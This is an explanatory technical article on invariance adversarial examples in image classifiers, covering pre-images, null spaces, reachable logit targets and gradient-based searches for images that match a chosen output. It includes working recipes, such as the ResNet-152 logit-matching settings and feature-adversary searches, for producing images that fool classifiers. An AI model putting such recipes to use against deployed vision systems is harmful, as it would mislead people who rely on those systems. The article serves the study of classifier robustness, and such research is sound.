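# Invariance adversarial examples: finding images that produce a chosen logit or confidence pattern

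## What it means for different images to produce the same output

An invariance adversarial example is an image that gets the same output from an image classifier as a reference image, even though people would put the two images in different classes. For example, a picture that anyone would call a dog might get exactly the same scores as a particular photograph of a goose. In the better-known sensitivity adversarial example, a change too small to matter to people changes the classifier's prediction. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the concept of invariance adversarial examples and argued that classifiers are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and also not sensitive enough to relevant ones.

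To find different images that produce the same output, a researcher chooses a pattern of outputs and searches for images that produce it. The researcher first has to specify which output must match, because a classifier computes several in sequence, and matching the last is a much weaker condition than matching the earlier ones.

### From pixels to a predicted class

An image classifier is a function whose input is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The function consists of layers. A typical layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of learned weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The outputs of the intermediate layers are called hidden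 activations.

The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The standard version of ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of the work on this subject, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier for it returns 1,000 logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into confidences. The confidence for class j is exp(zⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(zₖ) over all classes k, so the confidences are positive and add up to 1. The class with the largest confidence is the predicted class.

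### Pre-images, and how they nest

The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. Write Fᵢ(x) for the activations after layer i, F(x) for the logits and D(x) for the predicted class. Jacobsen and colleagues define three pre-images for an image x:

- the layer pre-image, all images x′ with Fᵢ(x′) = Fᵢ(x);
- the logit pre-image, all images x′ with F(x′) = F(x);
- the argmax pre-image, all images x′ with D(x′) = D(x).

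Each set in the list is contained in the one below it. If x′ and x have the same activations after layer i, the later layers receive the same input for both images and return the same logits, so the layer pre-image is contained in the logit pre-image. Identical logits have the same largest entry, so the logit pre-image is contained in the argmax pre-image. The reverse containments need not hold, because a later layer can map two different activation vectors to the same logits, and different logits can give the same prediction, as (2, 1) and (5, 0) do with two classes.

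Matching all confidences is slightly weaker than matching all logits, but stronger than matching only the predicted class. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so (2, 1) and (7, 6) both give confidences of about 0.73 and 0.27. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser match than all confidences. It studies the level set, which contains all images that get a given confidence p for one class, whatever their confidences for the other 999. If p is above one half, that class must be the prediction, so the level set lies inside the argmax pre-image.

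Some of the literature borrows the term "metamer" from vision science, where it means a pair of physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) applies the term to networks, for an input that produces the same activations as a reference image at a chosen layer but has different content. In the terms above, such an input belongs to the layer pre-image. Interest in such images predates the name "invariance adversarial example". *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) already discusses "fooling representations", images that fall into a category despite "distinctly incompatible semantics".

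### Why matching images have to exist

Matching all 1,000 logits means solving 1,000 equations in 150,528 unknowns. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* that a ReLU network divides the input space into convex regions, and that within each region the logits are F(x) = Ax + b for a fixed matrix A. Because A has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, at least 149,528 independent directions v satisfy Av = 0. Moving the image along any of these directions leaves every logit unchanged as long as it stays inside the region.

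The same count works for the other outputs.

| What has to match | Independent equations | Dimensions left |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 logits | 1,000 | 149,528 |
| All 1,000 confidences | 999, since they sum to 1 | 149,529 |
| One confidence | 1 | 150,527 |
| The predicted class | none, only inequalities | 150,528 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove the result in the one-confidence row for any continuously differentiable function whose gradient does not vanish on the level set. Matches also exist for continuous networks without linear pieces, because a theorem that Brouwer published in 1912 implies that no continuous function from a space of 150,528 dimensions into one of 1,000 can be one-to-one.

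Hidden layers are less clear-cut, because a layer can be wider than the image. Behrmann and colleagues worked out the pre-image of a single ReLU layer, where each positive activation gives an exact equation for the input and each zero gives only an inequality (the value before the ReLU was zero or less). In practice, the pre-image is a single image only when the positive activations supply as many independent equations as there are pixel values. They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, using a first layer of 3,500 neurons. They assumed that the pre-image was a single image for test digits with 784 or more positive activations, and found both bounded and unbounded pre-images for digits with between 723 and 784, and only unbounded ones below 723.

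When a layer is narrow, many different images can produce the same activations. In a network whose first layer had 100 neurons, the same researchers showed a "3", a "6" and a "4" with identical activations in all 100. Images that match at one layer also match at every later one, so the three digits get the same logits and the same prediction whatever the rest of the network computes.

Moving an image in some directions leaves the network's output unchanged, whichever image you start from. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026) identifies these directions in ReLU networks as the null space of the first weight matrix, which is the set of changes that the matrix sends to zero. This space often has a dimension comparable to that of the input. Li and Short, whose work the paper describes, replaced the part of an image that lies in this space. The resulting image was unrecognisable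 to the eye, but the network classified it as before.

It is therefore unsurprising that matching images exist. Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that "the existence of level sets alone is not very significant in itself". They find it remarkable that the level sets extend to images nearly identical to arbitrary images of other classes. The dimension count guarantees matching images only in the immediate neighbourhood of x, where a small enough step leaves an image that still looks like x. It doesn't show how far the pre-image extends or what its most distant images look like to people.

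Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the gap between the images a classifier accepts and the images people accept. They sampled images by starting from random noise and raising the network's confidence in one class step by step, normally to above 0.9. For a standard ResNet-50 image classifier, the samples spread over more than 130,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions, while natural photographs of a class spread over roughly 20.

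The larger figure, 130,000, needs careful interpretation. A condition like "confidence above 0.9" is an inequality, so the set of images that satisfy it already has all 150,528 dimensions in the sense used in the table. The 130,000 describes how evenly the samples spread over the available directions, and samples that begin as random noise begin evenly spread. The samples from such a standard network also look like noise to people, so they show a classifier accepting images with no recognizable content, which is a different failure from accepting a dog as a goose.

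### The oracle and the two kinds of failure

Deciding whether an output is wrong requires a correct answer to compare it with. The literature takes this answer from an oracle, a function o that returns an image's true class. In practice, a panel of people labels the images instead. Jacobsen and colleagues call a change to an image "semantic" if it alters the oracle's label and "nuisance" if it does not. A good classifier would respond to semantic changes and ignore nuisance changes.

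They define an invariance adversarial example as an image x′, different from x, that lies in one of the pre-images of x while o(x′) ≠ o(x). The definition doesn't say which pre-image, so anyone claiming to have found such an example needs to specify it, because a match on a hidden layer is much stronger evidence of lost information than a match on the predicted class. In a sensitivity adversarial example, which they call "perturbation-based", an algorithm makes x′ from x, the prediction changes, and the new prediction disagrees with the oracle. People usually see the same class in x′ as in x. Neither definition limits how far x′ may be from x.

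A model can have no sensitivity adversarial examples and still do terribly on invariance ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns one fixed class for every input. It has no sensitivity examples because nothing changes its prediction, and the pre-image of its output is the entire input space. The paper also describes a less extreme case, a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Most small pixel changes do not cross the threshold, so the classifier is very robust to them. But drawings that people read as a one and a four can become identical after thresholding.

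### One image, two reference images

Without a limit on distance, the two definitions can pick out the very same image. Let x′ look like a dog and get the prediction "goose". Set it beside a photograph of a goose that the classifier gets right: the prediction is the same and the human label differs, so x′ is an invariance example. Now set it beside an ordinary photograph of a dog that the classifier also gets right. The human label is the same and the prediction differs, which makes x′ a sensitivity example. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) write the two readings as

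x′ = x₁ + Δ₁, with D(x′) ≠ D(x₁) and o(x′) = o(x₁)

x′ = x₂ + Δ₂, with D(x′) = D(x₂) and o(x′) ≠ o(x₂)

where x₁ is the dog photograph and x₂ the goose. Only the reference has changed.

They also give a toy problem in which each point lies on one of two concentric spheres and its class is the sphere it lies on, so the oracle can compute the true label from the point's length alone. Their faulty classifier computes the length from every coordinate except the last and compares it with the midpoint of the two radii. In high dimensions, one coordinate adds very little to the length of a random point, and in their test this classifier could reach perfect accuracy on ordinary samples.

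Suppose the radii are 1 and 10, so the midpoint is 5.5. The point x₂ = (1, 0, …, 0) lies on the inner sphere. Raising its last coordinate from 0 to √99 (about 9.95) gives a point x′ of length 10, which lies on the outer sphere, but the classifier still computes a length of 1 and returns "inner". So x′ is an invariance example relative to x₂ and a sensitivity example relative to x₁ = (10, 0, …, 0), an outer-sphere point that the classifier labels correctly.

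### Norms, bounds and the trivial attack

Most evaluations limit the distance between the original image and the changed one. A norm expresses the size of a change as a single number: the L0 norm counts the changed pixels, the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A perturbation bound ε allows only changes whose norm is at most ε. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Salvatore and colleagues give L∞ with ε = 8/255 as the most common choice, which allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on the usual 0–255 scale.

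A bound on distance can rule out one of the two readings. In the spheres example, the inner-sphere point nearest to x′ is 9 away in L2 distance, while the nearest outer-sphere points that the classifier gets right are about 4.8 away. So x′ is a sensitivity example but not an invariance example under a bound of 5, and it is both under a bound of 9 or more.

Real images behave similarly. The images that Balasubramanian and colleagues produced for a standard ResNet-50 keep the confidence of a reference image but look like a destination image of another class. The largest change to any one pixel value of the destination image averaged 0.046, about 12/255. Under a bound slightly looser than the customary 8/255, a typical image would therefore count as a sensitivity example relative to the destination image. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (one trained on perturbed images so that small changes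 no longer flip its predictions), the average was 0.746, far above any such bound.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, wrote the bound into the definition. For a correctly classified image x, their invariance adversarial example is an image x′ that meets three conditions:

1. D(x′) = D(x);
2. o(x′) ≠ o(x), and o(x′) is not the "garbage class";
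3. ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

If an image shows none of the real classes, the oracle labels it as garbage. This rules out the noise pictures on the previous pages as invariance adversarial examples. The 2018 definition had no garbage class, so its oracle had to assign noise to one of the real classes.

Tramèr and colleagues need the bound because they compare only the predicted class. Without it, an attacker given an image of an 8 could simply find another digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. That digit has the same prediction and a different true label, so every ordinary test error would count as an invariance adversarial example. The 2019 paper required that an algorithm create x′ from x, but an algorithm that searches the test set and returns a misclassified digit would satisfy this too. Matching the full vector of logits also prevents this attack, since a digit mistaken for an 8 will hardly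 ever have the same ten logits as the original 8. The unbounded definition is therefore reasonable for a search on logits or hidden activations, but nearly trivial to satisfy for a search on the predicted class alone.

The bounded definition of a sensitivity example requires only that the prediction change within ε, and it assumes that no change of that size alters what people see. Tramèr and colleagues show that this assumption can be badly wrong. They replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of L2 size 19, and compared this with random noise of the same size, which leaves the bird in place. Their human study also found MNIST perturbations that change the class people see, within bounds that robustness evaluations use.

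Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is nearer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. If a distance isn't aligned, no single bound works around the images where this condition fails. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns such an image x into another class. A model that holds its prediction constant only up to ε* may still misclassify images of the same class that lie further out, and a model that holds it constant beyond ε* has invariance examples inside the bound. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding an aligned distance is at least as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

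## Choosing the target pattern, the layer and the starting image

Before searching for a matching image, a researcher must choose which output to match, what values it should take, and which image to start from. These choices determine what a successful search would show. They can also make success impossible, because some target patterns have no matching image.

### Confidences, logits and hidden layers

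Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax confidences, as with (2, 1) and (7, 6) earlier. In *Sigsoftmax*, Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018) write the log of a class's confidence as its logit minus log Σ exp(zₖ), which is the same for every class. A full set of confidences therefore determines the logits except for a constant added to all of them.

If three classes have confidences (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), their logits must be the natural logarithms of these numbers, about (−0.693, −1.204, −1.609), plus the same constant c. With c = 1.609, the logits are (0.916, 0.405, 0). Whatever c is, the first logit exceeds the second by 0.511 and the second exceeds the third by 0.405.

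Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the confidences. For example, if the confidences are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), doubling the logits squares every exponential, so the new confidences are proportional to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which gives (0.658, 0.237, 0.105). The ranking stays the same but the classifier is more confident. A comparison that ignores scale does not detect this change. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, attacked face recognition systems, including one that compares hidden activations by cosine distance. Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the two vectors, so two images can have a cosine distance of zero and still get different confidences.

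To match confidences while working with logits, a researcher can subtract the average logit from each one, which removes the free constant. Matching all the centred logits exactly is the same as matching all the confidences exactly. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) use the same subtraction to recover centred logits from the log-probabilities that language models return, and the algebra also holds for an image classifier.

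Matching logits and matching confidences can give very different results when the match is only approximate. Suppose one image gets the logits (10, 0, −5) and another gets (10, −5, 0). No confidence differs by more than 0.00005, but two of the logits differ by 5. A logit target is therefore stricter about classes with low confidence, which on ImageNet are nearly all of them. Jacobsen and colleagues used logits in their gradient-based search, which minimised the mean squared difference over all 1,000.

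Targeting only one class's confidence constrains the output even less. With three classes, a confidence of 0.5 for the first class fits both (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.01, 0.49).

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about an image can be recovered from a few logits or from many. They asked vision-language models (which take an image and a question and answer in text) whether a picture contained a certain object, then trained linear classifiers to predict properties of the picture from the logits of the answer. The top two logits, for "Yes" and "No", mainly carried information that affects the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added. With more logits, the classifiers could also predict properties not mentioned in the question, such as the object's material and size.

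This suggests that matching more logits constrains an image more, but the measurement covers only ordinary images and noisy versions of them. Jacobsen and colleagues matched all 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier using images with very different content, so conclusions drawn from the logits of ordinary images may not hold for images made by a search.

### When matching the logits also matches the features

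Many searches target the activations of the penultimate layer, usually called features. The last layer computes the logits from the features h as z = Wh + b, where the weight matrix W and bias vector b are fixed, so equal features always give equal logits. Whether equal logits require equal features depends on how many features there are.

*Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) gives the null space of a linear layer with n inputs and m independent outputs as n − m dimensions, the same formula as for pixels. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and, on ImageNet, 1,000 logits, so its features can change in 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. For this network, matching the features is therefore a stronger result than matching the logits.

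A ResNet-18 has only 512 features. If the 512 columns of W are independent, any change in the features changes at least one logit, so two images with identical logits also have identical features. Identical confidences usually imply identical features too. They allow the logits to differ by a common constant, but a change in the features can produce that difference only if the vector (1, 1, …, 1) is a combination of the 512 columns. If it is not, images with identical confidences also have identical logits and features. When the match is only approximate, the features may still differ considerably in directions where W has little effect.

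The first layer can also have a null space, in vision transformers as well as in ReLU networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and multiplies each by a weight matrix. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (2024) points out that this step must lose information whenever a patch contains more numbers than the layer returns for it. The small model DeiT-S turns each patch of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers into 384, so each of its 196 patches has at least 384 directions that don't affect the first layer's output. The total is at least 75,264 directions, half the dimensions of the image.

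### Copied patterns and invented ones

The safest target is one copied from a real image, because at least one image then produces it exactly. Jacobsen and colleagues take their target logits from an arbitrary "seed image" for this reason. Copying doesn't guarantee that a second image with different content produces the same pattern, but if the search fails, it isn't because the pattern is impossible to produce. The copied image also serves as the reference image that the definition of an invariance adversarial example requires.

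An invented pattern has no reference image, so the researcher needs to find two images that produce it and compare them. If people put the two in different classes, each can serve as the reference for the other.

An invented pattern may also be unreachable. The simplest example is a one-hot target, which gives one class a confidence of 1 and all others 0. Finite logits cannot produce it because exponentials are never zero. Rozsa and colleagues still used one-hot targets, which caused no problem because they stopped as soon as the network recognised the intended person. Their method accepts any vector as a target, at any layer, but may not be able to reach it.

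Rozsa and colleagues also tried a target between copied and invented, the average of a hidden layer's activations over up to 50 photographs of one person. They used twelve starting faces and about 2,620 people to imitate. For all but one of the starting faces, this target generally changed the image less visibly than the one-hot target did. In the attacks on the classification network, 41 to 45 people per starting face could not be imitated within 500 steps, and they were largely the same people each time. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the network has difficulty recognising these people. The repetition suggests that the failures were due more to the targets than to the starting images, although more steps might have reached some of those targets.

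### The limit set by the last layer

For logits, one can calculate part of what is reachable without running any search. Take a classifier with 512 features and 1,000 classes, and call the columns of its last weight matrix w₁ to w₅₁₂. Then

z = b + h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₅₁₂w₅₁₂.

Every image gives a logit vector z of this form, so the logits lie in an affine set (a flat set that need not pass through zero) of at most 512 dimensions within the 1,000-dimensional logit space. At least 488 independent vectors u are perpendicular to all 512 columns, and each satisfies u·z = u·b for every image. An image can produce a target exactly only if the target satisfies all of these equations, and an invented target almost certainly doesn't.

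The residual is the difference between the outputs that a search obtains and the target. It can't be smaller than the distance from the target to the nearest point of the affine set. If the target lies in a random direction from b, on average about 48.8% of its squared distance from b falls outside the set, so about 70% of the distance remains however long the search runs. A target in confidences has slightly more freedom because of the free constant. Kanai and colleagues prove that, for a last layer with d features and no b, the log-confidences lie in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions.

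Features that cannot be negative restrict the logits further, as in a ResNet, which computes its features by averaging ReLU outputs. For example, a classifier with two features and three classes could have the logits (h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂).

- The logits (3, 1, 2) are unreachable, because the third must equal the sum of the other two.
- The confidences that belong to (3, 1, 2) are reachable if features may be negative. The features (1, −1) give the logits (1, −1, 0), each exactly 2 lower.
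- If features cannot be negative, those confidences are unreachable too. The third logit is then never smaller than the first, so the classifier can never rank the first class above the third.

With 2,048 features, the 488 equations no longer apply, because 1,000 independent rows allow Wh to take any value. The sign restriction may still exclude some targets. Standard linear programming software can check whether Wh + b = t has a solution with no negative entry in h. A target is unreachable if no such solution exists, but a solution doesn't guarantee that an image can reach the target, because the earlier layers produce only some of the possible feature vectors from images with valid pixel values.

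Averaging the logits of several real images gives a new target that always passes these tests, because averaging preserves the equations and the sign restriction. But the target isn't reachable for models that normalise their features just before the last layer. Normalisation puts the features on a sphere, and the last layer stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues show that the logits of nearly all current language models lie on such a surface, or just inside it because of a small constant that prevents division by zero. Many vision transformers normalise at the same place. The average of two different points on an ellipsoid lies strictly inside it, and doubling a vector of logits generally moves it off the surface too.

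### What is known about the softmax bottleneck

Language model researchers call the rank limit the softmax bottleneck, a name from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). A language model has far fewer features than the tens of thousands of words or word fragments it chooses among. The paper proved that with too few features, no weights can reproduce the true probabilities in every context.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, studied which rankings of the classes are possible. Every ranking is reachable if the number of features is at least the number of classes minus one and the feature values are unlimited. With fewer features, some rankings are unreachable. For example, four classes and two features allow only 12 of the 24 rankings. There can even be classes that no feature vector ranks first. They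 used a linear programme to test for such classes in 7 language models and 143 translation models, and found them in 13 of the translation models. These classes were mostly rare and noisy vocabulary items.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) adds that, with two or more features, the limit does not prevent a model from identifying the most likely word and giving its probability to any desired precision. That result is about what well-chosen weights could express, but someone searching for an image has to use the trained weights, so the linear programme is the relevant check. Still, the experiments by Grivas and colleagues suggest that a target that specifies only the top class will rarely fail because of the rank limit. A target that specifies all 1,000 logits will nearly always fail, unless the researcher computed it from an image or built it to satisfy the equations.

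### Targets that fix only part of the output

A partial target that fixes 20 of 1,000 logits imposes 20 equations on the features, which 512 features can normally satisfy. The other 980 logits only need to stay lower. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that the rank limit does not restrict the top k logits for reasonable values of k.

The most studied partial target is the ordered top-K list, which specifies the K highest-ranked classes and their order. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, introduced it because an attack that targets only one class can leave the original class ranked near the top. They tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method that looks for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen class. In its most thorough setting, the attack always succeeded, but the correct class still had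 an average rank of 2.6 and was among the top five for 87% of the images.

Their method turns the list into a complete invented pattern. The first class on the list gets a logit of 10, and each following class gets 0.3 less. In the simplest version, all the other classes get a logit of practically zero. For a list of five, the confidences are about 0.33, 0.24, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.10, and the other 995 classes share about 0.015. Another version gives somewhat higher logits to classes whose names are similar in meaning to those on the list. The pattern only guides the search. The attack succeeds when the order is right, whatever the exact confidences, so it doesn't matter if the full pattern is unreachable.

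Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, argue that a full pattern is too restrictive because it also sets values for classes that are not on the list. They write the list as inequalities instead. With five classes and the ordered list (2, 3, 1), the requirements are z₂ > z₃, z₃ > z₁, z₁ > z₄ and z₁ > z₅. At each step, their method finds the nearest feature vector that satisfies the inequalities, then changes the image to move its features towards that vector. The calculation doesn't require the features to be non-negative, as a ResNet's are, so the target can be a feature vector that no image produces.

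On a ResNet-50 with K = 10 and 60 steps, it succeeded for 99.8% of images, compared with 10.0% for the earlier method of Zhang and Wu. The two methods differ in both the target and the way of searching, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the less demanding target.

Paniagua and colleagues also tested K = 20 on four ImageNet models (two convolutional networks and two vision transformers). If the rank limit were the main obstacle, the models with the fewest features should be the hardest to attack.

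| Model | Features | Equations that the logits must satisfy | Success at K = 20, 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0 | 25% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,024 | 0 | 92% |
| ViT-B | 768 | at least 232 | 60% |
| DeiT-S | 384 | at least 616 | 75% |

The ResNet-50 has the most features but the lowest success rate, so something other than the rank limit caused the difference, perhaps the small number of steps. An attack can also reach top-K targets without access to the weights. *GSBA^K* (2025) describes one that uses only the classifier's confidences.

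A top-K match is weak evidence of invariance because two images can have the same top 20 classes in the same order but very different logits. With K = 1, only the predicted class has to match.

### Noise or a photograph, free or bounded

The starting image matters because an enormous number of images usually match a target, and a search tends to find one that resembles its starting point. A researcher can also leave the search unrestricted (a free search) or keep it within a perturbation bound, and can use each combination of starting image and search type to study a different question.

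| Start | Limit | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | None | What does the target pattern determine about an image's appearance? |
| Photograph of another class | None | Does some image of a different class have the reference image's outputs? |
| Photograph of another class | Close to that photograph | Can an inconspicuous change give it the reference image's outputs? |
| Reference image | Close to the reference image | Can a small change alter the class people see while the outputs stay the same? |

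Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran searches of the first three types in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They took two photographs and changed the first, the starting image, until its penultimate-layer features were close to those of the second. For a standard ResNet-50, the result usually still looked like the starting image despite having nearly the same features as the second photograph, which is the goal of a search for invariance adversarial examples.

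For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the same free search produced images that resembled the second photograph, whichever image it started from. This held even when the search started from random noise and the second photograph showed a class absent from the training data.

Starting from noise is useful for this kind of question because noise has no recognisable content, so any object that appears in the result must come from the target pattern and the network. For the same reason, it is a poor way to look for invariance adversarial examples, since a result that still looks like noise belongs to the garbage class. To get an image that people will recognise as a dog, it makes more sense to start from an image of a dog.

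Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph in L2 distance. With the standard network, the search came close to the target features without moving far. With the adversarially trained network, it couldn't match them closely until the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training. Even under a tight limit, where the match was poor, the images already showed some recognisable visual features of the target photograph.

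Their bound is centred on the starting photograph, while Tramèr and colleagues' definition centres it on the reference image. A dog photograph that acquires a goose's features after a tiny change is still far from the goose photograph in pixels, so it doesn't meet that definition. To find an example that does, one can start from the goose photograph. The mismatch is then already zero, so a search that only reduces the mismatch would never move. The search also needs an objective that changes what people see.

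## Searching by gradient descent on the mismatch

The most direct way to search for a matching image is to run the usual training machinery on the image instead of the weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error while the images stay fixed. In this search the weights stay fixed, the error is the mismatch between the classifier's outputs and the target pattern, and the algorithm adjusts the pixels:

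1. Run the current image through the classifier and subtract the target from the outputs to get the residual.
2. Send the residual backwards through the network to find out how the mismatch would change if each pixel value rose slightly.
3. Move each pixel value a small step in the direction that reduces the mismatch.
4. Clip any value outside the valid range to the nearest valid one.
5. Repeat until the residual is small enough or the steps run out.

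### The gradient of the logit error

For a target t in logits, the usual measure of mismatch is the mean squared error

L(x) = (1/K) Σₖ (zₖ(x) − tₖ)²,

where K is the number of classes. If pixel value xᵢ rises slightly, logit k changes at the rate ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ, so by the chain rule its squared error changes at the rate 2(zₖ − tₖ) ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ. Averaging over the classes gives

∂L/∂xᵢ = (2/K) Σₖ (zₖ − tₖ) ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ.

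In matrix form this is ∇L = (2/K) Jᵀr, where r = z − t is the residual and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ, with a row for each logit and a column for each pixel value.

For ImageNet the Jacobian has about 150 million entries, but gradient descent doesn't require computing it in full. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, produces Jᵀr directly. It starts with the residual r at the logits and works back one layer at a time. At a linear layer it multiplies by the transposed weight matrix, and at a ReLU it sets the entries of inactive neurons to zero. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient for all 150,528 pixel values.

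The gradient is zero at a match because r is zero. It can also be zero without a match, but only if the rows of J are linearly dependent. They always are in a ResNet-18, which has fewer features than classes. When the rows are independent, some small change to the image reduces any remaining mismatch, unless clipping blocks it.

Each gradient is also a combination of the rows of J, so it is perpendicular to every direction that leaves the logits unchanged. A ReLU network has the same J throughout each of its linear regions, so while plain gradient descent stays in one region, it never changes the image along those directions. This is one reason results tend to resemble their starting images.

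### A classifier with three pixels

A classifier with three pixel values and two classes is small enough to follow by hand. Let its logits be z = Wx with W = [[1,0,1],[0,1,1]], so z₁ = x₁ + x₃ and z₂ = x₂ + x₃. The target logits are (2, 1). With two classes, the factor 2/K is 1, so the gradient is Wᵀr = (r₁, r₂, r₁ + r₂).

Starting at (0, 0, 0), the residual is (−2, −1) and the gradient is (−2, −1, −3). Each step subtracts half the gradient from the image:

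| Step | Image | Logits | Residual | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, −1) | 2.24 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 2) | (0.5, 1) | 1.12 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0, 0.75) | (1.5, 0.75) | (−0.5, −0.25) | 0.56 |
| 3 | (1, 0.125, 1.125) | (2.125, 1.25) | (0.125, 0.25) | 0.28 |

The residual halves at every step and the image converges to (1, 0, 1). If each step subtracted more than two thirds of the gradient, the search would overshoot further every time and the residual would grow.

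A search from (0, 3, 0) starts with the residual (−2, 2) and the gradient (−2, 2, 0), and converges to a different image, (2, 1, 0). Both results have the logits (2, 1). They differ by (1, 1, −1), which W maps to (0, 0), so moving an image in that direction doesn't change its logits. Every image of the form (1 + s, s, 1 − s) therefore matches the target, and the starting image alone determines which one the search finds.

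If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, only s = 0 keeps all three values valid, so (1, 0, 1) is allowed and (2, 1, 0) is not. Clipping (2, 1, 0) after the search gives (1, 1, 0), which has the wrong logits, (1, 1), so clipping has to happen inside the loop. The starting image (0, 3, 0) then becomes (0, 1, 0), and the search from there also ends at (1, 0, 1).

With these limits no image can produce the target (2.5, 1), because x₁ + x₃ is at most 2. Without them, (4/3, −1/6, 7/6) would match it. The clipped search stops at (1, 0, 1) again, with a residual of (−0.5, 0). The gradient there is (−0.5, 0, −0.5), so every step brightens the first and third pixels and clipping returns them to 1. Since the two rows of W are independent, the search stops because of the pixel range, not a shortage of features.

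### The ImageNet recipe

Jacobsen and colleagues ran this kind of search on a full-size network, to check that the failures they had found in specially built invertible networks also occur in ordinary ones. Their recipe is short:

- **Model:** a pretrained ResNet-152 from the torchvision library (their appendix calls it a "Resnet-154").
- **Loss:** the mean squared error over all 1,000 logits.
- **Optimiser:** Adam with PyTorch's default settings and a learning rate of 0.01, for 3,000 iterations.
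- **Limit on the change to the image:** none.

Adam is a variant of gradient descent that divides each pixel's recent average gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size. Its first step moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient by almost exactly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. In the three-pixel example, Adam would step from (0, 0, 0) to (0.01, 0.01, 0.01), while plain gradient descent would move in proportion to (2, 1, 3). Part of Adam's step lies along the ignored direction (1, 1, −1), so Adam can start from the same image as plain gradient descent and end at a different match.

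Jacobsen and colleagues describe the ResNet matches as approximate. They don't report the size of the final residuals or mention clipping in their appendix. Anyone repeating the experiment should record the residual and add the clipping step, because a match that depends on impossible pixel values isn't an image anyone could show to the classifier.

### Feature adversaries

Three years before that work, researchers were already matching hidden activations under a tight perturbation bound. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a starting image and a reference image (their "source" and "guide") and solved

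minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(x_ref)‖² subject to ‖x − x_start‖∞ < δ,

where φ(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer. They called the results feature adversaries. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, this search needs a reference image and a layer but no target label.

The bound limits each pixel value to its own interval. With δ = 10 on the 0–255 scale, a value of 100 must stay between 90 and 110. Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and keeps every variable inside its interval. A simpler version also works in practice. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes an iterative implementation in which the user sets the step size, the number of iterations and the layer.

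Sabour and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier with 154,587 input values, using its layer FC7, which has 4,096 activations and comes just before the class scores. For 100 random pairs of images with δ = 10, CaffeNet never assigned the result to the starting image's class, and in 95 cases it assigned the result to the reference image's class. Several other networks assigned between 97% and 100% of results to the reference image's class. Sabour and colleagues inspected the results themselves, without a panel of viewers, and found no natural image for which the reference was visible in the result. If people see only the starting image's class, each such result is an invariance adversarial example relative to the reference image, to the extent that the features match.

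To measure the match, they divided the final distance to the reference activations by the distance at the start.

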